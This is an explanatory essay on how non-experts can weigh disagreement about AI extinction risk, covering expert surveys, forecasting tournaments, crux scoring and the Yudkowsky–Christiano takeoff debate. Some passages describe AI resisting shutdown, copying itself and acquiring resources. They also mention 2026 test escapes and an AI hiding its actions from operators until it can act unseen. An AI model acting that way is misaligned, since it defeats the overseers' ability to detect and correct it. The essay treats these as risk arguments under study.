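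Anyone could fill in the survey, so it doesn't represent AI researchers in general. But it does show how people in a community could seem to have reached the same date independently when many of them had taken it from one report. In 2022 Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. A reader who then saw twenty people bring their dates forward by ten years might have been seeing one person change her mind and nineteen others follow her.

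The September warnings contain an echo like this. Hinton gave his 10% on *Newsnight* in answer to a question about Hubinger's figure, so it shouldn't count as an independent estimate. Anna Wang, an Anthropic researcher who had also worked at DeepMind, wrote that Coxon's view was common among her peers. Some of those peers then posted their own views, so a reader who counted both her report and their posts would have counted those peers twice. The sceptics' errors may be correlated too, since people who think a subject is silly hear mostly from others who agree.

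### Prizes, pay and stock

Coxon has the weakest credentials of the people named so far, and Ball finds it odd that a junior researcher's resignation set off the whole dispute. Hubinger has the most relevant job title, and Hinton has the most impressive prizes. But Hinton won them for making neural networks work, which is a different skill from predicting their effects on society. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, has likened the industry's present course to Russian roulette, so a novice who decides to trust the prizewinners will find that two of the three are alarmed and one disagrees.

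Marks's remark about seniority is stronger evidence if senior people became worried because of what they have seen, but they may have been worried from the start. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 and presented their new company as the more safety-minded one, so its earliest employees, who have had the most time to reach senior positions, were probably unusually worried when they joined.

The novice can also ask what each speaker stands to gain. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his stock would have vested. He still owns stock in OpenAI. Hubinger remains at Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that might reach $2 trillion. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people saw Hubinger's post as either a communications blunder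 or deliberate fear marketing, on the theory that a product that might end the world must be very powerful.

Hubinger's warning would have been a strange choice of marketing. He told investors that his employer had no plan for controlling what it was trying to build, and David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, called for the share sale to be paused. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, wrote that he would give up all his stock for a 1% better chance of survival. Thomas didn't have to give up anything to write that, but Coxon actually gave up his stock.

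Huang's interest is plainer, because Nvidia sells more chips if AI development continues at full speed. He has suggested that some of the talk of doom is meant to win business for the cybersecurity industry, but at the Goldman Sachs conference he described cybersecurity as a major opportunity for AI. Some of the other sceptics have interests too. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, who says the doomsday arguments "don't really hold water" and help the companies recruit, works for a cybersecurity firm and sits on an OpenAI advisory council. Emil Michael, who called the warning a "doom loop", is an official at the Pentagon, which is in a legal dispute with Anthropic.

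Having an interest makes what someone says less informative, though not necessarily wrong. Suppose Huang would deny the danger with a probability of 95% if it were small and 80% if it were large, since he has chips to sell either way. His denial then has a likelihood ratio of 95/80, or about 1.2, in favour of a small danger. Someone who gave a small danger a probability of 50% should move to 54%. A warning from Huang that AI might kill everyone would be much stronger evidence than his denial.

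Coxon's lost stock is good evidence that he is sincere. It is weaker evidence that he is right, because many people might have done what he did. If the danger were small and each of 5,000 AI researchers still had a one-in-a-thousand chance of resigning in alarm, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.999^5000, or more than 99%. We would therefore expect a resignation like Coxon's whether or not the danger was real. A better clue would be whether the proportion of researchers who resign in alarm is rising, and whether it is rising among people who weren't worried when they joined.

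That last condition matters because people choose their jobs. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone is much more likely to go into AI safety than someone who thinks the idea is absurd, so the field would be full of worried people even if nothing they learned there was alarming. This objection applies less to Coxon than to Hubinger, because Coxon's job was to make the models more capable. Similarly, people who expect AI to go well are more likely to join a company to build it. People also find it harder to change sides once they are famous for a view, which applies to LeCun as much as to Hinton.

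### Do people worry because they know more?

If the least worried experts haven't heard the arguments, a novice should give their opinions less weight. Severin Field looked into this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts. The experts fell into two clusters, those who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent.

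Field also asked the experts which AI safety ideas they knew. Only 21% had heard of *instrumental convergence*, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, because those help with almost any goal. It is one of the main reasons people give for expecting a misaligned AI to be dangerous. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas like this. Still, 78% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so the survey doesn't show that the profession dismisses the subject.

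Field took the result to mean that clearer explanations might help. On this reading, the unconcerned experts feel that way because nobody has told them about the danger.

But the pattern could also arise if explanations changed nobody's mind. Suppose 1,000 researchers hear a two-minute version of the argument. A hundred find it convincing, read more and learn the vocabulary. The other 900 think it is silly, but 100 of them learn the vocabulary anyway. Half of the 200 people who know the terms are worried and none of the other 800 are, though nobody has changed their mind since hearing the two-minute version. Similarly, most people who can explain what it means for Mars to be in retrograde probably believe in astrology, but that isn't evidence that astrology is true.

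The forecaster Nuño Sempere raises a related worry in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023). Clever people have spent years looking for reasons to fear AI, and no group of similar size has worked as hard on reasons not to. A novice who reads everything may therefore find the case for alarm better developed than the case against, whichever is right.

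A survey taken at one moment can't show which of these readings is right. That would require teaching the arguments to a random group of researchers and checking whether their estimates moved more than those of an untaught group. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents who had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9% for extinction or something similarly bad, compared with 5% for those who had thought little. Even if learning caused the whole difference, four percentage points can't explain why some experts say zero and others say 95%.

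The opinions most worth finding are those of people who know the arguments well and reject them. Jain and LeCun must at least have heard the arguments. When such a person names the step they think is wrong, a novice can look into that step.

### Track records

Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence, because anyone may be able to check a prediction later, even if only an expert could have made it. For example, a layman who can't calculate the date of an eclipse can still see whether it happens on the predicted day.

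Huang told Klein that the doomers' record was "horrible", and Ball (2026) argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong. In one famous example, Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years or so, but hospitals still employ radiologists. But Hinton was right about neural networks, which he kept working on for decades while most of his colleagues thought they were a dead end.

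Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, examined Yudkowsky's record of predictions in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). He thought that many people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good, were giving too much weight to Yudkowsky's very high estimates of AI risk. Around 1999, Yudkowsky had expected powerful nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest, and thought it would lead to human extinction by default. In 2001, he thought his own small team might build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel argued that because Yudkowsky had twice been so confident about dramatic events that didn't happen, he deserved no special deference when he predicted another.

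Others replied that Yudkowsky was barely out of his teens at the time and has since disowned what he wrote in those years. They also objected that Garfinkel had picked out the failures, as he admitted, and that Yudkowsky had worried about AI long before almost anyone else took the subject seriously.

Both sides have a point, but about different abilities. Noticing early that AI would matter shows that Yudkowsky can spot an important question. It doesn't show that his probabilities are well judged, which a novice needs to know before adopting his figure of 95%. His early failures do count against his probabilities, though not by much, since they are more than twenty years old. A proper test would compare all his forecasts with other people's on the same questions. Few of the speakers in September 2026 had made enough precise forecasts for such a test, although Coxon has now made one that people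 can check fairly soon, telling the Wall Street Journal that by the end of 2027 things "could be out of control already".

### When two experts are equally good

Suppose two experts do equally well on Goldman's tests. Philosophers call people *epistemic peers* on a question if they have the same evidence and are equally good at assessing it. David Christensen gives an example in *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). Some friends split a restaurant bill, and two of them work out the shares in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. They are equally good at arithmetic, so each should now think the other is about as likely to be right.

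Adam Elga defends the general principle, known as the *equal weight view*, in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). Before the bill came, you would have said that you and your friend were equally likely to be right in any disagreement. Now that you disagree, the mere fact that $43 is *your* answer gives you no reason to think otherwise. Hinton seems to follow something like this principle when he lowers his own estimate to allow for other people's opinions.

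Thomas Kelly replies in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) that this leaves out the evidence the two people started from. Suppose that evidence supports a probability of 20%, and one peer correctly says 20% while the other mistakenly says 80%. On the equal weight view, both should move to 50%, just as they should if the evidence had supported 80%. Kelly thinks the peer who judged correctly is entitled to stay closer to 20%, because she has good reasons for her answer as well as the news that someone disagrees.

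The difficulty is that the person who reasoned badly feels just as entitled to their view. Kelly can answer that a bad reasoner's confidence doesn't cancel a good reasoner's reasons. This seems right, but neither of them can use it to find out which one they are.

Each side allows exceptions that matter for AI. Christensen says that if your friend announces a share of $450, more than the whole bill, you needn't split the difference. A literal 0% or 100% for an event nobody understands is a little like that. Elga accepts that the equal weight view has little force in tangled disputes such as the one over abortion, where people on opposite sides disagree about so many connected questions that neither had reason to regard the other as a peer in the first place. LeCun and Yudkowsky are in much the same position, since they disagree about what today's models could turn into, how an AI would come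 to have goals and whether engineers would catch the faults in time.

A newcomer isn't a peer of either man on the technical questions, so her own opinion on them should count for little at first. Kelly's argument becomes useful once she has followed some of the reasoning herself. For example, she can notice without any expertise that two forecasts cover different periods, and she shouldn't abandon that observation because a famous person seems to think otherwise.

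### Two newcomers

Neel Nanda, who later led a DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of AI models, wrote in *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety* (2022) that he was paralysed early on by the idea that he had to work out the whole case for himself before he was allowed to act on it. He came to think this advice mixed up two purposes. People deciding whether AI safety is worth working on can reasonably rely heavily on others' judgement, since a beginner's conclusions are unlikely to be more accurate. They do need their own views to do good research, because they have to choose which experiment to run next. Nanda built his up slowly, largely by talking to researchers and repeating their arguments back until they agreed he had understood.

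Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen, who had technical training and was active in effective altruism in Finland, had less success. In *How I failed to form views on AI safety* (2022), she describes reading the introductory material and discussing it with people who were convinced, yet still being unable to say whether she believed the argument. Her essay is valuable partly because such accounts are rare. People who become convinced often go to work in the field and write about it, while those who remain unsure mostly move on without writing about it.

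Nanda could proceed without answering the big question because he had found a smaller one that he needed to answer for his work. Hyvärinen's experience suggests that a careful person can study the big question for a long time and end up no surer. If so, a newcomer who waits for a settled view before acting may wait for years.

### When to defer

A workable rule is to think a question through yourself if the answer would change what you do and you could understand the evidence in the time you have. Otherwise, the rule is to defer to someone else and write down who it is.

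Marta, an invented civil servant, is wondering whether to move into AI policy. She would make the same choice whether human-level AI was five years away or ten, so she can take her timelines from other people. But her decision does depend on whether governments could make AI companies slow down if they wanted to. That question is worth several weekends of her time, and she may well judge it better than Hinton, because she knows how long it takes a ministry to write a regulation.

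When she defers on a question, she should choose her experts before she knows what they think, or she will be tempted to pick those whose views she likes. She should choose them from different employers and fields so that they don't all share the same mistakes. Then she should check whether any of them have a measured record of accurate forecasts.

Marta should also keep two numbers, one for what she would believe if she ignored other people's opinions and one for what she believes after taking them into account. Michael Aird recommends this separation in *Independent impressions* (2021). Suppose her own reading leads her to a p(doom) of 2%, her panel of experts averages 6%, and she settles on 5% because she trusts the panel more than herself. She should act on the 5%, because it uses everything she knows.

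When a colleague asks for her opinion, though, Marta should give both figures, so that nobody counts her experts twice. Otherwise, a colleague whose own estimate is 20% might hear Marta's 5% and come down to 10%. If Marta then took that 10% for an independent opinion, she would be adjusting her estimate partly in response to herself.

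## Forecasters and AI specialists who could not persuade each other

Marta's last check is whether an expert has a measured record of accurate forecasts. All superforecasters have one, but most of them know less about AI than the people who build or study it. In 2022 and again in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which later set up the LEAP panel, brought superforecasters and AI specialists together to argue and recorded whether anyone changed their mind.

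### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, counts 169 participants: 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. They worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, so the institute couldn't pay people for accuracy. Instead, it offered bonuses for writing persuasive reasons and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts.

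The median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023). The two groups differed most over AI. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. People who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, so part of the gap may come from different views of how fragile civilization is in general.

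Few people changed their minds, even among the most active. Some participants later blamed the format. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a pandemic forecast and then often waiting more than a week for comments, by which time he had forgotten his reasoning. Others missed being able to talk, since most discussion took place in written comment threads. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters.

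Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, suggest a less flattering explanation, that participants looked for support for what they already thought. If they had weighed the evidence ideally, their forecasts would have moved closer together over the four months. The bias would be especially strong on questions too distant for anyone to prove them wrong. As evidence, the paper reports that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and that they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

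The first of those findings also has an innocent explanation, since someone who expects a few ordinary years followed by a fast takeoff would make ordinary short-range forecasts and alarming long-range ones. The second is harder to explain innocently, though it could come from whom the members of each group spend time with. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

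### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people, a single topic and video calls. This was an *adversarial collaboration*, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The participants were 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 AI specialists who were concerned about the risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project. A peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

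For eight weeks, participants read background material, made forecasts and argued. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' fell from 25% to 20%.

The concerned group's five-point drop overstates the debate's effect. Three of the six members who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. To close the remaining gap, from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 208.

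The study's definition of an existential catastrophe may have widened the gap. It covered extinction, or a collapse that keeps the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. A future in which AI systems permanently hold power over billions of comfortable humans wouldn't count. In a comment on the institute's summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected to the emphasis on extinction. He thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI in general.

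Researchers in other fields who try this kind of collaboration don't often convert each other either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scientists surveyed said their collaboration had changed someone's beliefs, 24% said it had not, and 41% said it was complicated.

### Four explanations for the stalemate

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations. One was that the two sides hadn't taken in each other's arguments. The blogger Scott Alexander had suggested this about the tournament, where many people first encountered the argument that AI could cause human extinction while working on a dozen other questions. The 2023 project found moderate evidence against this explanation, since both groups could summarize the other side's arguments well. The evidence against it is stronger for the sceptics, who spent more than twice as many hours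 on the project as the other group and still hardly changed their views.

Newcomers seem easier to persuade. At the hour-long Harvard event mentioned earlier, in March 2026, Nate Soares gave a short talk and then answered objections from the physicist Greg Kestin and the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median estimate of the 89 people who took both surveys rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, although the mean rose by only six points. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

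Soares and Kestin wrote the study, and no similar audience spent an hour with LeCun for comparison. The newcomers may have changed their minds because the arguments are good, or because they heard from Soares first. But the ten self-described experts mostly kept their views while many newcomers in the same room changed theirs, which is at least consistent with what happened in 2023.

There was little support for the second explanation, that the groups expected different things to happen soon. If it were right, events would settle much of the dispute by 2030. But superforecasters and experts in the tournament had often agreed about the next few years of AI while disagreeing about extinction, and the 2023 project found no near-term question that accounted for much of the gap. Constantly debated topics, such as AI's effect on the economy over the next few years, turned out to be weak cruxes.

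The two groups also had different cruxes. The concerned participants' best cruxes were about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that had demonstrably tried to gain power. A breakthrough in alignment might therefore reassure the concerned participants without changing the sceptics' views, since the sceptics weren't very worried about alignment to begin with.

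For both groups, one highly informative question was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because a trusted colleague's change of mind would signal surprising new evidence. That is reasonable, but if everyone waits for the others, a whole group can keep the same view for years and then change it together, as the people who followed Cotra's timelines did.

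The third explanation, that the two groups had different expectations about the long run, accounted for the disagreement much better. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 (the sceptics' median was 90% and the concerned group's was 88%). But the concerned group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, or that a long tail of tasks would still need people. Why those obstacles would take centuries to overcome is still unclear, and the institute listed this as a question for further research.

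The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including AI halving the population or making people's lives miserable on average. The concerned group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3% would fall before 2100, roughly 19 times the 0.12% they gave for an existential catastrophe by then. They must therefore expect most of these bad outcomes to come later or to fall short of an existential catastrophe as the study defined it.

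The last explanation was that the groups had different worldviews. Many sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which makes human extinction within a lifetime unlikely even before considering AI. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. These views match the first section's comparisons of AI to the steam engine and to a cleverer species, and no experiment before 2030 can show which one AI resembles. The concerned participants were also more willing to trust an argument with several theoretical steps, while sceptics wanted to see the dangerous behaviour happen.

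The groups differed less in their values. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on AI debates in a well-known podcast, sorts disputed premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. The moral premises hardly seem to matter here, because many sceptics thought the risk was far too high for comfort even by their own estimates. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying. These two sceptics might give a minister much the same advice as the concerned group would.

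### What a crux is worth

The institute needed a way to score cruxes so that it could compare them. The likelihood ratio isn't enough, because it ignores how likely the news is to arrive. Learning that an AI had seized a nuclear arsenal would alarm any sceptic, but a sceptic who puts the chance of that happening by 2030 at one in a million will almost certainly learn nothing by waiting for it.

*Value of information* takes both into account. It measures how much a person expects the answer to a question to reduce their uncertainty. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, measure uncertainty in bits:

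H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A fair coin has an uncertainty of 1 bit and a certainty has none. If p is the person's present probability of catastrophe, q is the probability that the crux happens, and p₁ and p₀ are what the person would believe if it did or didn't, then:

value of information = H(p) − [q H(p₁) + (1 − q) H(p₀)]

Rosenberg and colleagues give two examples of a fairly good crux. The last two columns apply the formula to them, and the final column compares each crux with having an oracle tell the person whether the catastrophe will happen.

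| Person | Now | If the crux happens (20%) | If it doesn't (80%) | Value | Share of the oracle's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 6.2% | 29.7% | 0.042 bits | 5% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 3.37% | 0.41% | 0.0075 bits | 9% |

For the concerned person the crux is good news, such as a success in alignment, and for the sceptic it is bad news. Each person's two possible later beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the starting figure, because someone who expects to be more worried in 2030, on average, has a reason to be more worried now. The calculation is 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25% for the concerned person and 0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% = 1% for the sceptic.

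The same requirement makes it hard for a crux to bring two people closer to agreement. Suppose a concerned person at 25% and a sceptic at 1% both see a 20% chance that a safety test will find something alarming. If it does, the concerned person will go to 40% and the sceptic to 3.4%. If it doesn't, they will go to 21.25% and 0.4%. The gap between them will be 36.6 points in the first case and 20.85 in the second. The average gap is 0.2 × 36.6 + 0.8 × 20.85 = 24 points, the same as before the test, so they don't expect to end up any closer even though both will learn something.

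The average gap between their risk estimates shrinks if they disagree about what the test will find. Suppose the concerned person gives the alarming result a 50% chance, and would move to a risk estimate of 35% if it occurs or 15% if it doesn't. The sceptic gives it a 10% chance, and would move to 5.5% or 0.5%. If we give the alarming result a 30% chance, halfway between their probabilities, the average gap falls to 0.3 × 29.5 + 0.7 × 14.5 = 19 points. So the best convergent crux is an event that one person expects, the other doesn't, and both would take seriously. Two groups who mostly agree about the next few years won't have many such cruxes.

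The best question in the study was whether METR or a similar organization would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics said that real demonstrations of this kind would make them more concerned, and the concerned participants said that several more years without any would reassure them. For the median pair, learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 points to 21.48, or by about 5%. The break-outs of summer 2026 look more like such a demonstration than anything available in 2023, though escaping from a test is easier than surviving outside one.

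Several cruxes together might narrow the gap more than one does. If ten of them were independent and each removed 5% of the remaining gap, the gap would shrink by about 40%. But they aren't independent, since if METR finds power-seeking AI, other alarming news is also more likely. The institute also didn't ask how people would react to combinations. It has kept looking for better questions. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and drew up 75 questions.

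### Asking language models for cruxes

Finding cruxes this way takes weeks of expert time, so it would help if a language model could do it. Dai and colleagues gave eight models 293 questions from the betting site Polymarket, along with recent news, and asked them for one crux for each question that would be settled within a set 30-day period. They compared the betting price in the 24 hours before and after each crux was settled, because the price should change a lot when a good crux is settled.

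The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.016 bits. Picking moments at random scored 0.007, and picking the largest price move in hindsight scored 0.129. Only the top three models did significantly better than random. Scores rose with general ability, so newer models may do better. But the weakest model tested, GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023, already scored 0.009.

A small change in wording could make a crux almost useless. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, people bet on whether any would be returned by the end of the year. One model's crux was whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and the price moved by 0.135 bits when they did. Another model's crux was whether a suspect would be both arrested and charged. The charges came four days later, after the market had reacted, so that crux scored only 0.002.

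Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, instead tested whether a model can predict which facts its own forecasts will depend on. For each of 59 college basketball games, they had a model name these cruxes in advance, then write nine separate forecasts from the same scouting reports, and they looked for the facts on which the forecasts differed. Before one game, the model predicted that free throws would matter, but the points on which its forecasts differed included whether one team had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

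The predicted and actual cruxes overlapped less than they did after Reber and colleagues shuffled the two lists together at random. Shuffling makes any two lists more alike, so the lower score shows that the original lists differ systematically, not that the predictions were worse than guesswork. The model was still poor at predicting its own reasoning.

Neither experiment asked a model to find the cruxes between two people, and there is no liquid market to score p(doom) against. But people may be no better than the basketball model at predicting what would change their estimates. A newcomer can easily copy the more reliable method by estimating the same risk on several days without looking at the earlier answers. If the estimates differ, any assumption that changed between them is a good candidate for a crux.

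### Track records, three years on

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) shows that both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group had given to what actually happened. The first three rows are language models' test scores in mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

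| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The specialists' advantage disappeared on other subjects. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, especially the specialists, who expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

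A newcomer deciding how much more to trust the specialists than the superforecasters about AI could weight them about 2.5 to 1, the ratio of the average probabilities the two groups gave the four AI results. This is more cautious than multiplying each group's probabilities together, which would favor the specialists by about 65 to 1 but assumes that the results were independent. All four questions depended on whether language models would improve faster than people expected, so one surprise could account for all four results.

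The two groups' median estimates of the risk of AI extinction by 2100 are 3% and 0.38%, which average 1.7% with equal weights. Weighting the higher median 2.5 to 1 gives 2.3%, and weighting it 65 to 1 gives 3.0%. No weighting can exceed 3%, so someone who suspects that the risk is 20% can't find out whether they're right by grading these two groups more carefully.

Even the cautious weight depends on the assumption that people who forecast test scores well also forecast extinction well. The institute found no sign of this when it sorted the participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' views on long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, so the most accurate participants were not reliably more or less worried than the others.

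A real connection could still exist, because accuracy on 38 questions is partly luck, which weakens the observed correlation. That correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting skill. If that share were a quarter, a true correlation of 0.4 would show up as 0.2. A commenter on the institute's announcement noticed that several forecasters who had done well in other contests gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster, but admitted that the examples were few and that the forecasters belonged to the same community.

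A worse problem with using this record as a weight is that forecasters could score well by assuming that the world would stay much the same. Many of the 38 questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change. Someone who relied on this assumption would have an excellent record until the year it failed, and many sceptics' low estimates of AI risk depend on the same assumption.

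The results give more support to combining forecasts than to choosing which forecasters to trust. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, a large improvement, but it didn't beat a rule that extended current trends. Taking a median cancels errors that people make in different directions, but it can't remove an error they share. Both groups' medians were too high for carbon capture, for example.

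Marta could therefore use track records for only some lines of her sheet. They give her a reason to lean towards the specialists on how soon AI will reach some level of ability, but almost none on whether such an AI would kill everyone. She should weight the two groups about equally on that second question until more questions have answers.

Many more questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to popularize the subject, will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists gave it 9%. If he says it does, the likelihood ratio will be 9 in the specialists' favour, but if he doesn't, it will be 99/91, or about 1.09, in the superforecasters' favour, which is hardly enough to change how much weight anyone gives each group.

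## Yudkowsky and Christiano on the speed of takeoff

The sceptics and the concerned participants couldn't find a question about the next few years that would resolve much of their disagreement. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano had the same problem in the autumn of 2021, although both already took the danger of AI seriously. Yudkowsky expected AI to jump from fairly useful to overwhelming, while Christiano expected fast but continuous progress that everyone would notice.

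Yudkowsky had been arguing about takeoff speed since at least 2008, when he debated the economist Robin Hanson. Alexander recalls in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Hanson expected a gradual takeoff like the Industrial Revolution, with inventions building on one another over decades or centuries. Christiano expects a much faster takeoff than that. He and Yudkowsky disagree about the last few years before superintelligence.

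### What "slow" means

In a 2018 essay, Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At today's growth of about 3% a year, output takes 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, which the world as a whole has never come close to. A takeoff would count as slow if output grew by 10%, 15%, 22% and 30% in four successive years and then by 100% in the fifth.

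The word "slow" misleads people who know Nick Bostrom's older definitions from *Superintelligence*, which AI Impacts lists. Bostrom's slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, his moderate one months or years, and his fast one minutes to days. Christiano's slow takeoff would be moderate on this scale.

Yudkowsky opens the debate by going through the essay section by section (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He expects growth to stay at about 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds", because he thinks laws and institutions hold the economy back more than a lack of technology does. He says that people can already design a vaccine in a day and the remaining delay is bureaucratic, and that perfect translation software wouldn't abolish immigration rules. So he thinks AI could improve a great deal without much effect on world output, until some system no longer needs anyone's permission.

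### Why each man thought history was on his side

Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one, which would also transform the world because it would be nearly as useful. He adds that investors would have reason to fund the weaker AI first. If it is worth raising some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth raising half as much to train one that could only transform it, because investors would collect six months of enormous profits.

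Yudkowsky more or less accepts the first step but rejects the second. He says chimpanzees have at least 95% of the machinery in a human brain but far less than 10% of our effect on the planet. He also points to the Wright brothers, whose earlier prototypes didn't fly 80% slower than the Flyer, and to Bitcoin, which had no predecessor with most of the same ideas and a tenth of the transactions.

Christiano responded to the chimpanzee comparison by arguing that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not usefulness. The ability to do science came later, as a side effect of changes that helped in other ways. Engineers will be trying to make AI useful at every stage, so he expects its usefulness to rise more steadily. He did regard nuclear weapons as a real exception to the usual pattern of gradual improvement.

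Yudkowsky replied that this explains away the evidence without replacing it. He argued that evolution adds only a few genes at a time, so if it got from chimpanzees to humans, there must be designs for which a small change brings a huge gain in generality. AI researchers might come across one too.

The human case shows that such jumps are possible. It is much weaker evidence of how likely one is when thousands of well-paid engineers are looking for exactly that kind of gain and will sell each partial success. Christiano has the stronger argument on this point, but it shows at most that a jump is less likely. Someone who thinks a jump would kill everyone will still want to know how much less likely.

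The two disagreed even about recent cases. Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, as a break in the trend. In a later session of the debate, Christiano said Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump, and asked whether neural networks had made a noticeable bump in the graph of chess programs' strength over time. Progress might look smooth on a graph of computing power but not on a graph of games won. Yudkowsky himself says that someone who searches afterwards will always find some part of the process that looks continuous.

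### Would smaller failures come first?

Christiano's extra years matter because people could use them to learn. He expected incredibly powerful AI to arrive in a world where "crazy stuff is already happening" and most people were alarmed. On this view, weak systems would fail first, in ways that resemble the dangerous failures of strong ones. Engineers could study those failures, and governments would have concrete problems to legislate about.

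Yudkowsky doubted that the small failures would be visible. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators has a reason to do nothing suspicious, because it would probably be caught. Once it can hide everything, it can act without that risk. Its behaviour might therefore change suddenly even if its skill at hiding improved gradually.

He also doubted that people would use a warning well. During the Covid pandemic, he said, rich countries bought vaccines for themselves and let regulators work at their usual pace instead of building more factories. He expected that if an early AI began to avoid actions its operators would notice and dislike, most operators would just be pleased that it was behaving well, and that if one company did stop, another would carry on.

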